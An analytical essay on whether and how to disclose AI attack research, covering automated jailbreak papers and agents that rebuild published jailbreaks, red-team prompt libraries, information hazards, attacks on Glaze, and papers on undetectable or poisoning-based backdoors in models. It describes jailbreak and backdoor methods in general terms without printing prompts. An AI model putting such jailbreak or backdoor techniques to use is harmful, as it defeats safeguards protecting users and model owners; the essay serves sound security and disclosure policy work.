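*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents an automated method for getting past some of the strongest safeguards in use. According to the impact statement, the team disclosed the attack at least six weeks before publication to the two companies whose systems it had tested. Both repeated the attack with the institute and started work on defences.

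The paper explains the main idea but omits significant details of the algorithm, and the team released neither code nor attack strings. According to a footnote, the omissions include improvements to the method's efficiency and stability, and some human-written jailbreaks.

Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing at all. The attack exploits basic properties of a common type of defence, so no single patch will remove it. The main idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar. The research also points to a better defence, which is to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

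The last reason is the most convincing, because any company can act on that advice without seeing the attack. The team offers no evidence that attackers are already working on the idea. If they are, that also weakens the case for withholding the details, at least as a way of stopping skilled attackers. Withholding them makes more sense as protection against less skilled attackers, and it also helps companies that use similar safeguards but were not among those the institute warned.

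In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, tested how three leading models hold up against an attacker who keeps trying over a long conversation. The paper withholds the prompts that succeeded, on the grounds that their exact wording could help abusers without a matching benefit to research. It also withholds two of the five harmful goals the attacker pursued. Researchers can ask the author for the missing material.

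Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies, because the prompts relied on familiar ways of disguising a request and revealed no new technical vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for withholding them. If the exact wording would help attackers enough to be worth hiding, it would also help a company block the prompts. A company whose current model fails against an old trick still has something to fix, even if the finding may not be new enough for a paper. However, an independent researcher who reported such prompts might have waited a long time for an answer.

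A bigger problem is that, according to the paper's list of contributions, the release includes the specially trained model that wrote the attack prompts. Anyone with the hardware to run that model could use it to write new ones. Withholding the original prompts therefore protects against people who would copy a prompt from a paper into a chatbot, but does much less against people who can run a large model themselves.

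*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates jailbreaks and tests them on 46 models. In their NeurIPS checklist, the researchers say they release the code and overall results but withhold the attack records, the generated prompts and the model checkpoints, which are saved copies of trained weights. The code comes with public instructions for preparing the data and running the main experiments.

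Someone who wants the prompts would have to recreate the missing model first. That takes computing time and some skill, which probably deters casual users but not a well-equipped group. Withholding the records may protect more, since the records would presumably show which prompts defeated which models. The checklist also includes a warning about offensive content as a safeguard, though the warning protects readers and does not hinder attackers. The checklist does not mention telling any of the developers.

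Of the three teams, only the one at the UK AI Security Institute reports checking whether its omissions would slow anyone down.

### Rebuilding an attack from the paper

Davies and colleagues observed experienced research engineers trying to implement the method from the public version of the paper. They concluded that anyone attacking a real system would have to do substantial research and development to fill in the missing details. UK AISI's post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* adds that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

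This is better evidence than most authors offer, but the impact statement omits how many engineers took part, how long they had, whether any succeeded, and whether they used AI coding tools. The several weeks the company researcher took are also hard to interpret. If the institute supplied the missing details, the delay shows how difficult the attack is to build, but it is little evidence of what withholding the details achieved.

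In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks, from 26 papers, into running code without human programming. Each took 28 minutes on average. The rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the papers reported, with an average difference of 0.26 percentage points.

That average does not show what withholding code achieves, because the agents could consult the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks. The relevant attacks are the other eight, which came from seven papers with no usable code, so the agents had only the text. The papers reported an average success rate of 90.0% for these eight, and the rebuilt versions reached 85.6%. The worst rebuilt version was 11.8 points below its published figure, and the best was 2.0 points above.

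Leaving out the code can hinder honest researchers more than attackers. An attacker whose jailbreak works 86 times in 100 instead of 90 can simply try again, but the difference matters more to a researcher who wants to check the paper. One of the eight attacks succeeded 80% of the time when the agents rebuilt it, although its paper reported 91.8%. Without the original code, it is hard to tell whether the reported rate was inflated or the agents made a mistake.

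Eight attacks is a small sample, and all eight were fairly simple, each taking the agents between 159 and 499 lines of code. Fang and colleagues also tested five attacks that did have official code, rebuilding each one with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

Having the code added about 5 points for an attack that took 118 lines and almost 49 points for one that took 1,385. The average benefit was 20 points, but this may be higher than usual because Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks after the agents' versions had beaten the published results by a wide margin. Still, it makes sense that code helps more with longer programs, which contain many small decisions that a paper doesn't mention. Fang and colleagues think the official code mostly settled such details and did not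 add new ideas.

The two studies suggest that leaving out the code does little to protect people from a simple attack if the text explains it fully. It protects them more from a complicated attack, although even the weaker rebuilt versions often worked. Leaving out ideas or essential steps should protect people more, because the agents cannot copy what the paper does not contain, so someone has to rediscover it.

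The comparison is imperfect. The institute's attack took months to develop, so it would have been hard to rebuild even from a complete description. The institute also observed people, whereas Fang and colleagues used AI agents. Neither study shows how well agents would do with the institute's abridged paper. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* ran on models from late 2025, and newer models may be better at working out missing steps by experiment.

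Authors can now test how much protection their omissions provide by giving a coding agent the draft and seeing whether it produces a working attack. If it does so in half an hour, withholding the code will achieve little. The authors then have to cut the explanation as well or accept that publishing the paper amounts to full disclosure.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also makes earlier decisions to withhold code less protective. Someone who left the code out of a paper in 2024 was relying on the effort of writing it to deter misuse, and agents can now do much of that work. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that their system may lower the barrier to misuse. They recommend "responsible deployment and release practices" without specifying any, and they have made the system's code public.

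### What withholding costs

Withholding details makes research harder to reproduce, and authors can withhold too much. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the protein study because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The published version used gated access, which let the team give qualified researchers material it would not give everyone.

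Withholding material also makes errors harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues found a mistake by reading a defence's code, and attack papers can contain similar mistakes. A paper that overstates an attack can lead a company to spend money on the wrong defence. If the author alone decides who may see the evidence, the people most likely to find the mistake may never get access.

Withholding the details of an attack also hinders defenders, because a company that knows only the general nature of a flaw can try to repair it but cannot directly test the repair against the original attack. MLCommons deliberately accepts this drawback. It wants developers to know in general terms how their models fail, but withholds the test prompts so that they will fix the broader weakness. This is sensible for a benchmark that MLCommons will run again, but less helpful to a small company that receives a single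 warning and has no security staff to write its own tests.

Gated access tends to favour people who are already well connected. The UK AI Security Institute could work directly with the companies whose safeguards it broke, and could offer help to a researcher who wanted to reproduce the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they have needed personal contacts inside companies to get the right team to look at a finding, and that most researchers have none. When a few organisations exchange the details privately, they can check one another's work, but everyone else has to trust them.

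Formal rules don't necessarily solve this. The protein study's committee asks applicants for their affiliation, which an independent researcher such as Owiredu-Ashley might find hard to provide. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the two hidden goals to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not say how someone becomes verified. A student at a little-known university could fail both tests despite having a good reason to ask.

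A government or a well-funded criminal group may be able to rebuild the attack without requesting access. Access restrictions mostly stop people who lack both credentials and resources. Some are amateurs who would misuse the attack, and others are researchers who might have found a flaw in the paper or a defense against the attack.

Better procedures could reduce this unfairness. Whoever controls the material could publish the criteria for access, set a deadline for answering requests, let rejected applicants appeal to someone else, and report the number of refusals. Where possible, they could judge applicants by their research plan and their ability to store the material safely, and give less weight to who employs them.

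Authors can also say when they will reconsider. They could promise to release their prompts once the affected model is no longer in use, much as the model-stealing team published the widths of retired OpenAI models. This works when one company runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model has no retirement date, so releasing an attack on one may never be clearly safe.

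## The case for not writing some attack papers

If an attack will never be safe to release, researchers could leave the paper unwritten or choose a different project from the start. Some people favor this because they think defenders learn too little from many attack papers to make them worth writing, and others because they think a few would do too much harm. The two arguments mostly apply to different papers, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

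### Papers that teach too little

A 2025 post in ICLR Blogposts, the ICLR conference's blog track, questions the value of most new jailbreak papers. Its author complains that they look alike and that the subject has become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", a reference to the collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed for years to raise accuracy by small amounts. The author describes the typical jailbreak paper as taking a well-known weakness and reporting a variation that succeeds 5% more often.

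The author wants researchers to look for unknown weaknesses, and thinks better ways of exploiting known ones are of little academic interest. Current practice supports this view, since researchers still test a model's robustness with the original version of GCG, an early automated jailbreak, rather than its slightly stronger successors.

The post argues that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, using requests that the model's own policy tells it to refuse. Another fictional scenario or way of encoding a request doesn't count as new. Neither does a small change that gets around a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Attacks on new kinds of system, such as agents or models that handle images as well as text, are more likely to be worthwhile. The post advises anyone without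 a very good reason to write a jailbreak paper to work on something else.

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 talk at ICML, similarly argues that research on optimised jailbreaks had taken up too much of the literature, with little thought about whether the results mattered for real safety problems. It adds that this research had mostly ignored attackers who work over several turns of conversation, although they are very common.

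Some of the small gains may not be real. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, tracks over 400 jailbreak papers and often cannot reproduce a reported success rate without reconstructing details that the paper left out. If an attack works once in 100 tries, and each try is independent, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. Two papers could therefore report 1% and 98% for the same attack because they allowed different numbers of tries. Rebuilding an attack also changes its score, by more than 11 points in one of Fang and colleagues' cases. A 5% improvement could easily disappear in differences of that size.

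The ICLR post also records objections from colleagues. One is that researchers judge their own impact badly and tend to believe theirs is the paper worth writing. The post agrees, and suggests consulting colleagues and outside reviewers while planning a project. That should help, though colleagues who also write jailbreak papers may share the bias.

Another objection is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The author largely agrees with this too, but would prefer that people work on more promising problems where they can. This is reasonable advice for an experienced group. A student may need to start with a small problem, but could learn much the same skills by rebuilding a published attack and trying it on a new defence.

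Some colleagues also think the cycle of attacks and patches is working, because systems are getting harder to break in practice. The author replies that most of this progress comes from surrounding models with complicated closed systems, which make outside evaluation harder, and that people have still broken every system in some way.

The argument about value concerns how researchers spend their time and doesn't imply that minor papers are dangerous. Someone who finds a small variation on an attack that gets past a company's latest patch should still tell the company, even if no conference would accept the paper.

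### Papers that could do too much harm

The argument about harm is older. Lent and colleagues say common ways to minimise harm in cybersecurity include anonymising data, limiting what researchers publish, and not doing the study. They cite Macnish and van der Ham's *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice* (2020), which holds that minimising harm to participants takes priority over the interest of the research, particularly when participants have given little or no consent.

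Macnish and van der Ham's main academic example is Encore, a project that measured internet censorship. Website owners installed a script that made visitors' computers try, without the visitors' knowledge, to reach sites that a government might block. The project collected measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries. In some of those countries, trying to open a banned site can attract the security services' attention. A leading networking conference accepted the paper in 2015 but attached a statement that it did not endorse the experiments.

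Encore put people at risk while it was running, but in most attack studies the researchers attack their own copies of a model, and the danger begins when other people learn the result. They can therefore do the study, warn whoever needs to know, and publish nothing. To justify not doing the study at all, they would need reason to think that the knowledge would get out even if they didn't publish it, or that it would be useless to defenders.

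*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or help someone cause it. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, which saves an attacker from searching through many other options.

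The code and prompts in a working attack are data hazards, which authors can withhold. Withholding them does not help with an idea hazard, such as a jailbreak simple enough for an AI agent to rebuild from the text. A headline number alone can create an attention hazard, as seems to have happened with the Poison Fountain campaign.

Military research, as Bostrom discusses it, is the closest parallel to attack research. A country develops a weapon, the design leaks, and the country later has to fight against its own invention. A country that is already far ahead may therefore be safer if it slows down.

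Suppose a university group could build a backdoor that no existing tool detects, five years before any criminal would think of it, and defenders would need two years to develop a detector. If the group publishes, criminals can use the backdoor for those two years. If it keeps quiet, criminals start five years later, and can use the backdoor until someone notices it and for the two years it then takes to develop a detector. Noticing a stealthy attack could take a very long time, so publishing may well be better. Silence is better if criminals would probably never have had the idea, or if no detector is possible and publishing only makes the damage start sooner. Telling a few defenders privately is better than either, as long as they can build the detector and keep the secret.

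The case against writing an attack paper is strongest when the harm would be severe, attackers are unlikely to find the idea soon on their own, they could act on the idea alone, and publication would not lead to a defence. Few attack papers meet all four conditions. NeurIPS's rule against research meant to make weapons more lethal covers some of the clearest cases.

These conditions apply to very different papers from the ones the ICLR post criticises. A paper that breaks a widely trusted defence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's attack on some of the strongest safeguards in use, easily passes the post's tests but may also help attackers a great deal. A 5% improvement on an old jailbreak probably helps attackers as little as it helps defenders.

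The two arguments can still support each other when researchers repeat earlier work. USENIX Security warns that the benefits of an action may no longer outweigh its harms once earlier results have supplied the knowledge. Defenders may learn almost nothing from the tenth paper to list prompts that defeat current chatbots, but attackers still get new prompts from it.

### The dispute over prompt libraries

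Red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, sometimes post libraries of their prompts without writing a paper. In *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, posted in November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox asked them to stop. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful details from an adversary.) Miessler (2025) replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, which quotes much of Cox's post.

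Cox argued that publishing successful attack prompts makes nobody safer, because no patch exists for them. A company that hardens its system against even 50,000 prompts is still exposed to a nearly infinite number of variations, and an attacker can start from a published prompt and keep changing it. Cox concluded that a red team that keeps a public library of these prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

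Miessler answered that people had said the same about Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks on software, and that it was up to Cox to explain why prompts were different. He argued that defenders who understand an attack can build partial protections even without a complete fix, and that stopping 50% to 90% of attacks reduces the risk considerably. He also thought that serious attackers had long known how to generate and combine prompts automatically. He said the testers he knows do not publish any prompt that worked on a real client.

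The two therefore agree about customers' prompts but disagree about generic ones. Miessler is probably right that a skilled attacker doesn't need a library of generic prompts. But if AI makes such prompts easy to generate, defenders can generate them too, and the library matters less to everyone. He also concedes that Cox's comparison of prompts to zero-days is a nearly decent argument. Zero-days are unpatched software flaws, and most security researchers would not release their details immediately. Miessler's replies give good reasons to publish techniques, but less convincing reasons to publish the exact wording, which a tester can often leave out, as his friends do for their customers.

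Large collections of attacks do interest companies that build models. Schulhoff reports in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all cited the work behind HackAPrompt, a competition he ran that collected more than 600,000 attacks. These citations show that the companies found the work relevant, but they don't show how much safer it made their models.

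Others worry that models will learn from published attacks. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) found that widely circulated test prompts can enter training data and make a model fail more often on those particular prompts. MLCommons feared the opposite, that models would learn to pass a published test. Either way, the score stops reflecting how the model behaves in general. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* says that sharing among professionals has usually seemed worth the risk, but doubts that this will hold much longer now that any public write-up can become training data. A model could presumably pass on a technique to someone who would never have found the original post.

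Cox's own later work shows how hard it is to keep to a rule against publishing. *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026) explained how attackers could use a testing method from her 2025 paper with Niklas Bunzel. She said that she had warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year, that they had ignored her, and that publishing was the only way forward. Supporters of full disclosure gave much the same reason in the 1990s. A general method is also an idea hazard, and may stay useful to attackers longer than a list of prompts.

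### The cost of leaving a flaw alone

If researchers don't study a flaw, attackers can still find and exploit it. Lent and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider the harm that forgoing a study might do, as well as the harm of conducting it. In their sample of 80 papers, for example, 97% dealt with English, and only one dealt with a language with very little training text, Tibetan. Yet the research they cite suggests that multilingual models may be easier to attack than English ones, and that attackers can use less common languages to get past safeguards. Researchers probably neglected these languages out of habit rather than caution, but the neglect leaves both their speakers and other users exposed. Lent and colleagues would like researchers to involve the communities concerned, but they recognise that waiting for consent could also leave people at risk.

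Researchers also can't always tell in advance how harmful a result will be. If researchers had abandoned the 250-document study as too dangerous, developers might still believe that larger models are harder to poison.

USENIX Security accepts that a team may discover harm only after doing the research, and asks the team to document what happened and try to put it right. But the conference considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it. Many attack researchers can foresee much of the harm their work could do. For example, a team that sets out to hide a backdoor from a particular detector knows what success would look like. Lent and colleagues want teams to discuss harm from the planning and funding stage onwards, when the project is still easy to change. A team could also agree on a stopping point, for example by testing an attack on small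 models first and seeking advice before trying it on anything people use.

It is less clear who should give that advice. Bostrom describes, without endorsing it, one response to information hazards, which is to bring in outsiders because scholars tend to favour their own field. But outsiders can miss the problem. The ethics boards of two leading American universities declined to review Encore because they did not consider it research on human subjects. Macnish and van der Ham also cite a study covering 700 such boards that found many did not know what to look for in computing research. Security researchers understand the technology better but disagree about the harms. Lent and colleagues found some papers that warned of misuse and others whose authors saw no risk in their work. A useful adviser would need to understand both the attack and the people it might affect, and should have no stake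 in the paper.

Bostrom is also wary of suppressing information, because clumsy attempts can convince an adversary that an idea is valuable, restrictions have often served special interests, and ignorance is frequently more dangerous than knowledge. These are good reasons not to ban whole areas of attack research. They are weaker reasons against a researcher quietly choosing another topic, because that choice doesn't reveal that there was anything to find.

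The argument about value holds up well against these replies, because little is lost if a researcher wrongly skips a small improvement to a known attack. The argument about harm applies only to the rare study whose likely result would help attackers, give defenders nothing they could use, and otherwise probably stay undiscovered for years. Researchers who suspect they have such a project can reasonably abandon it. If they already have the attack, they should still look for someone who could use a private warning, because they may be wrong about what defenders can do.

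## Whether the flaw can be repaired

When authors should publish a flaw also depends on what defenders can do about it. Carlini's rule is that the easier a flaw is to patch, the stronger the case for giving the system's owner time to patch it, rather than publishing at once.

A typical flaw in a website can be fully patched. Once the developers correct the code on their server, every visitor gets the new version and the flaw can do no more harm. Carlini's example of the opposite extreme is a break of AES or RSA, two standard methods of encrypting data. Everyone could switch to another method, but anyone who had kept copies of files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Carlini would publish such a break quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets. Delay wouldn't protect files already in circulation, and meanwhile more people would encrypt their data with a broken cipher.

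Carlini treats new schemes for sharing private datasets in encrypted form the same way. Once someone has released a dataset, nobody can recall it. A new scheme also starts with no users, so nearly everyone it could hurt has not yet adopted it.

As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that an attacker could have used to withdraw other students from the university. This flaw is harder to classify as repairable or not, because a competent programmer could have fixed it, but the people who built the system had left and nobody still there could. Carlini kept the flaw out of public view for four years. Publishing it would have helped attackers without protecting anyone, since students had to use the system and no other university was likely to adopt it. Even when no fix is coming, publishing quickly helps only if it would lead someone to avoid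 the flawed system.

### A worked example

Delaying disclosure helps current users if a fix reaches them before attackers do. It hurts people who adopt the system in the meantime and would have stayed away if they had known about the flaw. A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows when each effect is larger.

Suppose *N* people use a system and *n* more join each week. The authors can publish today or wait *T* weeks for a fix that will protect a share *s* of the users. Assume that attackers learn of the flaw only from the paper, that they then harm everyone still exposed, and that nobody joins after publication. Publishing today harms *N* people. Waiting harms (1 − *s*)(*N* + *nT*). Waiting is therefore better when

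*sN* > (1 − *s*)*nT*.

The left side is the number of current users the fix saves. The right side is the number of newcomers it fails to save. With 10,000 users, 500 newcomers a week and a wait of 12 weeks, the results are:

| Share of users the fix protects | Harmed if authors publish today | Harmed if authors wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 12,800 |
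| 0% | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Waiting is better here if the fix protects more than 37.5% of users. For a young system with only 1,000 users and the same growth, the threshold is about 86%, so authors should wait only for a nearly complete fix. In the Berkeley case, publication would not have kept any student away, so *n* was effectively zero and waiting could do no harm.

The model leaves out the chance that attackers find the flaw without the paper. If they might find it during the embargo, waiting protects fewer people. If they might never find it, the authors could also say nothing. Suppose nobody can fix the flaw, and attackers would find it either after 100 weeks, when 60,000 people would be using the system, or not at all. If the chance of discovery is 50%, silence harms 30,000 people on average, compared with 10,000 for publishing today. If the chance is 10%, silence harms 6,000 on average,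 which is better than publishing. The two options are equal when the chance is one in six.

Carlini's advice about unpatchable flaws depends on the assumption that attackers already have the attack or are likely to get it. This is often reasonable, and AI tools are making it more so, but authors can seldom quantify how likely it is to be true.

### The Glaze dispute

Carlini wrote the post during a quarrel over Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago. Glaze makes small changes to a picture to stop an image generator trained on it from learning the artist's style. Carlini co-wrote *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which tested Glaze and similar tools and found that simple, readily available image-processing techniques removed much of the protection. After the paper came out,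 Zhao criticised Carlini on a public Discord server with 15,000 members, and the post was Carlini's reply.

Carlini argued that Glaze, like a broken cipher, can't be patched. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can download the protected pictures and wait for a researcher to break the tool, and the artist can't update those copies. A better version of Glaze would come too late for everyone who had already posted pictures, and more artists would rely on the old one with each day of delay. Carlini and his coauthors sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but saw no point in waiting for a fix. In the model above, this amounts to setting *s* at zero.

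The Glaze team's reply was friendlier than the Discord exchange might suggest. The team thanked the researchers for testing Glaze rigorously and for disclosing the attack before making it public. It rebuilt the attack and confirmed that it significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. In these tests the attack often damaged the picture too, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The team later added results from the researchers' own code, which produced better pictures than the team's reconstruction. It also acknowledged that the attack tended to work best on smooth, flat-coloured art and on styles that image generators already model well, such as anime. It released version 2.1 with some short-term changes to resist the attack.

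The main disagreement was whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, which goes further than the paper's title. The team replied that spam filters and antivirus programs are valuable even though none is future-proof. People copy artists' styles every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it. The team also expected artists to understand that the contest would continue and to reprocess their pictures whenever a new version came out.

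Carlini was thinking of existing users whose pictures other people had already downloaded, while the Glaze team was thinking of those who could still replace the pictures on their websites. A company that collected millions of images last year still has the old versions, but someone who decides today to imitate a particular illustrator will download whatever is online now. Processing the pictures again helps only against new downloads. The Glaze team's reply does not mention copies that people already have, so it leaves Carlini's main argument unanswered, but Carlini's argument gives little weight to the protection that artists get from an updated version.

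The two sides were closer on timing. The Glaze team received the draft early enough to reproduce the attack and prepare version 2.1, and did not complain in its reply that the attack was published too soon. For a longer embargo to help artists, they would have had to process their pictures again before the attack became public, and few would have gone to that trouble without being told why. Since the attack was simple enough for others to find, publishing quickly was probably right.

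Updates had not resolved the problem a year later. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), an international team found critical weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. People had downloaded the tools almost nine million times in total. That figure doesn't show how many downloads came after the 2024 paper, but it is a reason to doubt the model's assumption that publication stops people from joining.

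### Open-weight models

A flaw in an open-weight model is usually harder to repair than a website bug but easier to repair than a broken cipher, because only some of the people who have the old weights will replace them with corrected ones.

Suppose, with the same invented numbers as before, that a backdoor in an open-weight model endangers the businesses that run it, and that three in ten of them would install a corrected version. A 12-week embargo leaves 11,200 businesses exposed, more than the 10,000 exposed by publishing today. If the developer can produce the same correction in four weeks, waiting leaves only 8,400 exposed. A short embargo can therefore be worthwhile for an open-weight model even when a long one isn't. The finder could also use the time to warn the websites that distribute the model. If they stopped offering the old version, fewer businesses would start using it.

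This works because the businesses running the model want the fix. With a jailbreak, the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep the old copy. The people the attacker might use the model to harm can't protect themselves by avoiding it, so publishing the jailbreak quickly does as little for them as it would have done for the students at Berkeley. A simple reading of Carlini's rule would still favour immediate publication, because no corrected version will help against the attacker.

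Nobody can recall released weights, but the developer can still change its next model. A private warning may lead the developer to test for the weakness before releasing that model's weights. A public report of how badly the current model failed may lead other developers to do the same, and authors can publish this result through partial release, withholding the prompts.

Carlini's rule fits leaks of training data better. If a published model has memorised private information, anyone with a copy can try to extract it, and a delay only gives other developers time to make the same mistake. Carlini usually publishes such attacks as soon as he finds them, but he made an exception for the attack on ChatGPT because OpenAI could block it.

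### Backdoors that no test can find

A paper on planting backdoors may describe an attack that hasn't harmed anyone yet. Carlini's point about a broken cipher, that most of the damage is already done, doesn't apply to such an attack. The case for publishing quickly is that people who buy or download models need to know which checks they can trust.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone paid to train a classifier can add a backdoor that the customer has practically no chance of finding by trying inputs and looking at the answers. They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, even a customer who has all the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. Both results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly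 that some problems would take any computer far too long to solve.

An embargo would have achieved little, since the result concerned no particular company's product and nobody had a patch to prepare. Dishonest suppliers did learn from the publication that such backdoors were possible, but customers also learned that a clean test report from a supplier they don't trust is weaker evidence than they might have thought.

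Two years later, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, now working with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, published a partial defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proved that an owner can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. As a toy example, suppose a model should triple any number it receives, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for 7. An owner who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 20, and gives the model 27 and 20 instead. The answers are 81 and 60, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The backdoor has no effect because the model never receives 7, and the owner doesn't need to know that 7 is the trigger.

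The trick works because the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The 2024 paper extends it to models that make some errors and to several more complicated patterns. Nobody knows a suitable pattern for spotting tumours in scans or continuing a sentence, so the trick doesn't help most of the models people use.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more encouraging result about backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Some of these backdoors respond to a whole family of triggers, such as any text written in a particular style. Blocking these triggers one at a time does not work, so a defender has to work out the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. Kaneko proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that no defender could work out.

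In the proof, the attacker labels training examples according to the secret rule, and the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can train a model in the same way and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. No backdoor in the experiments worked for the attacker while defeating the defender.

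The result is less reassuring for an owner who suspects nothing, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and someone has to find those first. Kaneko treats noticing a backdoor and removing it as separate problems from working out its rule, and proves nothing about either. The proof also covers only attackers who convey the rule through the labels of the poisoned examples, not those who write the backdoor directly into the weights or, as in the 2022 construction, tamper with the random choices made during training. It therefore offers some reassurance to a developer who trains on text from the web, but none to a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger.

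Publishing the 2022 proof seems to have led to defences. The 2024 paper is an attempt to answer it, and Kaneko uses it to show where the new proof stops applying. These defences cover limited cases and took two and four years, longer than any ordinary embargo would have lasted. Two of the original authors also wrote the 2024 paper and might have done so without publishing the proof first. Kaneko works elsewhere and could not have responded if they had kept the proof private.

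People who find a backdoor in a real model should give the owner as many triggering inputs as they can, even if they withhold those inputs from the public, because Kaneko's proof shows that the owner needs examples to work out the rule.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The case is close to Carlini's example of a flaw to publish immediately. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant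 to withstand quantum computers.

Part of this flaw, like Carlini's example, cannot be patched. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* quotes a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. No new standard will protect the copies they hold. Some equipment may also be beyond repair, because devices check a digital signature before they accept new built-in software, and the means of checking can be built permanently into the hardware. The NSA warned that such parts may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

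Organisations can protect future messages by changing their encryption, but the change is slow. A bank that switches next spring protects what it sends from then on. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Many organisations will take longer. Publishing the methods today could expose messages that would have been safe if sent after the switch.

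Secrecy may even protect some of the messages that adversaries have already collected. Carlini treats data encrypted with a broken cipher as lost, but an adversary can't read it without knowing how to break the cipher. If adversaries need another five years to learn how, many of the business plans and passwords will no longer matter, although medical records still will. Carlini's argument is strongest for a break that any good cryptographer might find next month, and weaker for one that two companies found with models nobody else can use.

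How much weaker depends on how long those companies stay ahead. Both found weaknesses within a few months, though they don't make clear whether they found the same ones, and other laboratories are also building powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They use this to defend their own cryptography research, which the NSA had asked both companies to suspend, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But if adversaries will soon make the same discoveries, the methods won't stay secret for long either, and organisations have less time to switch.

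OpenAI and Anthropic gave a warning without publishing the method, an option Carlini's rule doesn't cover. A prompt warning can achieve much of what Carlini wants from prompt publication, because people then know to stop relying on the flawed system. But this warning is too vague to do that well. The companies named no algorithms, so an engineer with hundreds of systems to change can't tell which are most urgent, and outside cryptographers can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

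In Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount* (2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says that it had received a briefing but "we can't give you all the details yet". Briefing a company that carries a large share of internet traffic makes sense and fits Carlini's suggestion to warn prominent targets. Telling the US government first is more awkward for people in other countries, because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems and could use an unpublished weakness itself.

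The preparations may also give hints to attackers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a common standard for elliptic-curve cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether their findings affect P-256, but the announcement gives anyone searching for the weaknesses a plausible place to start.

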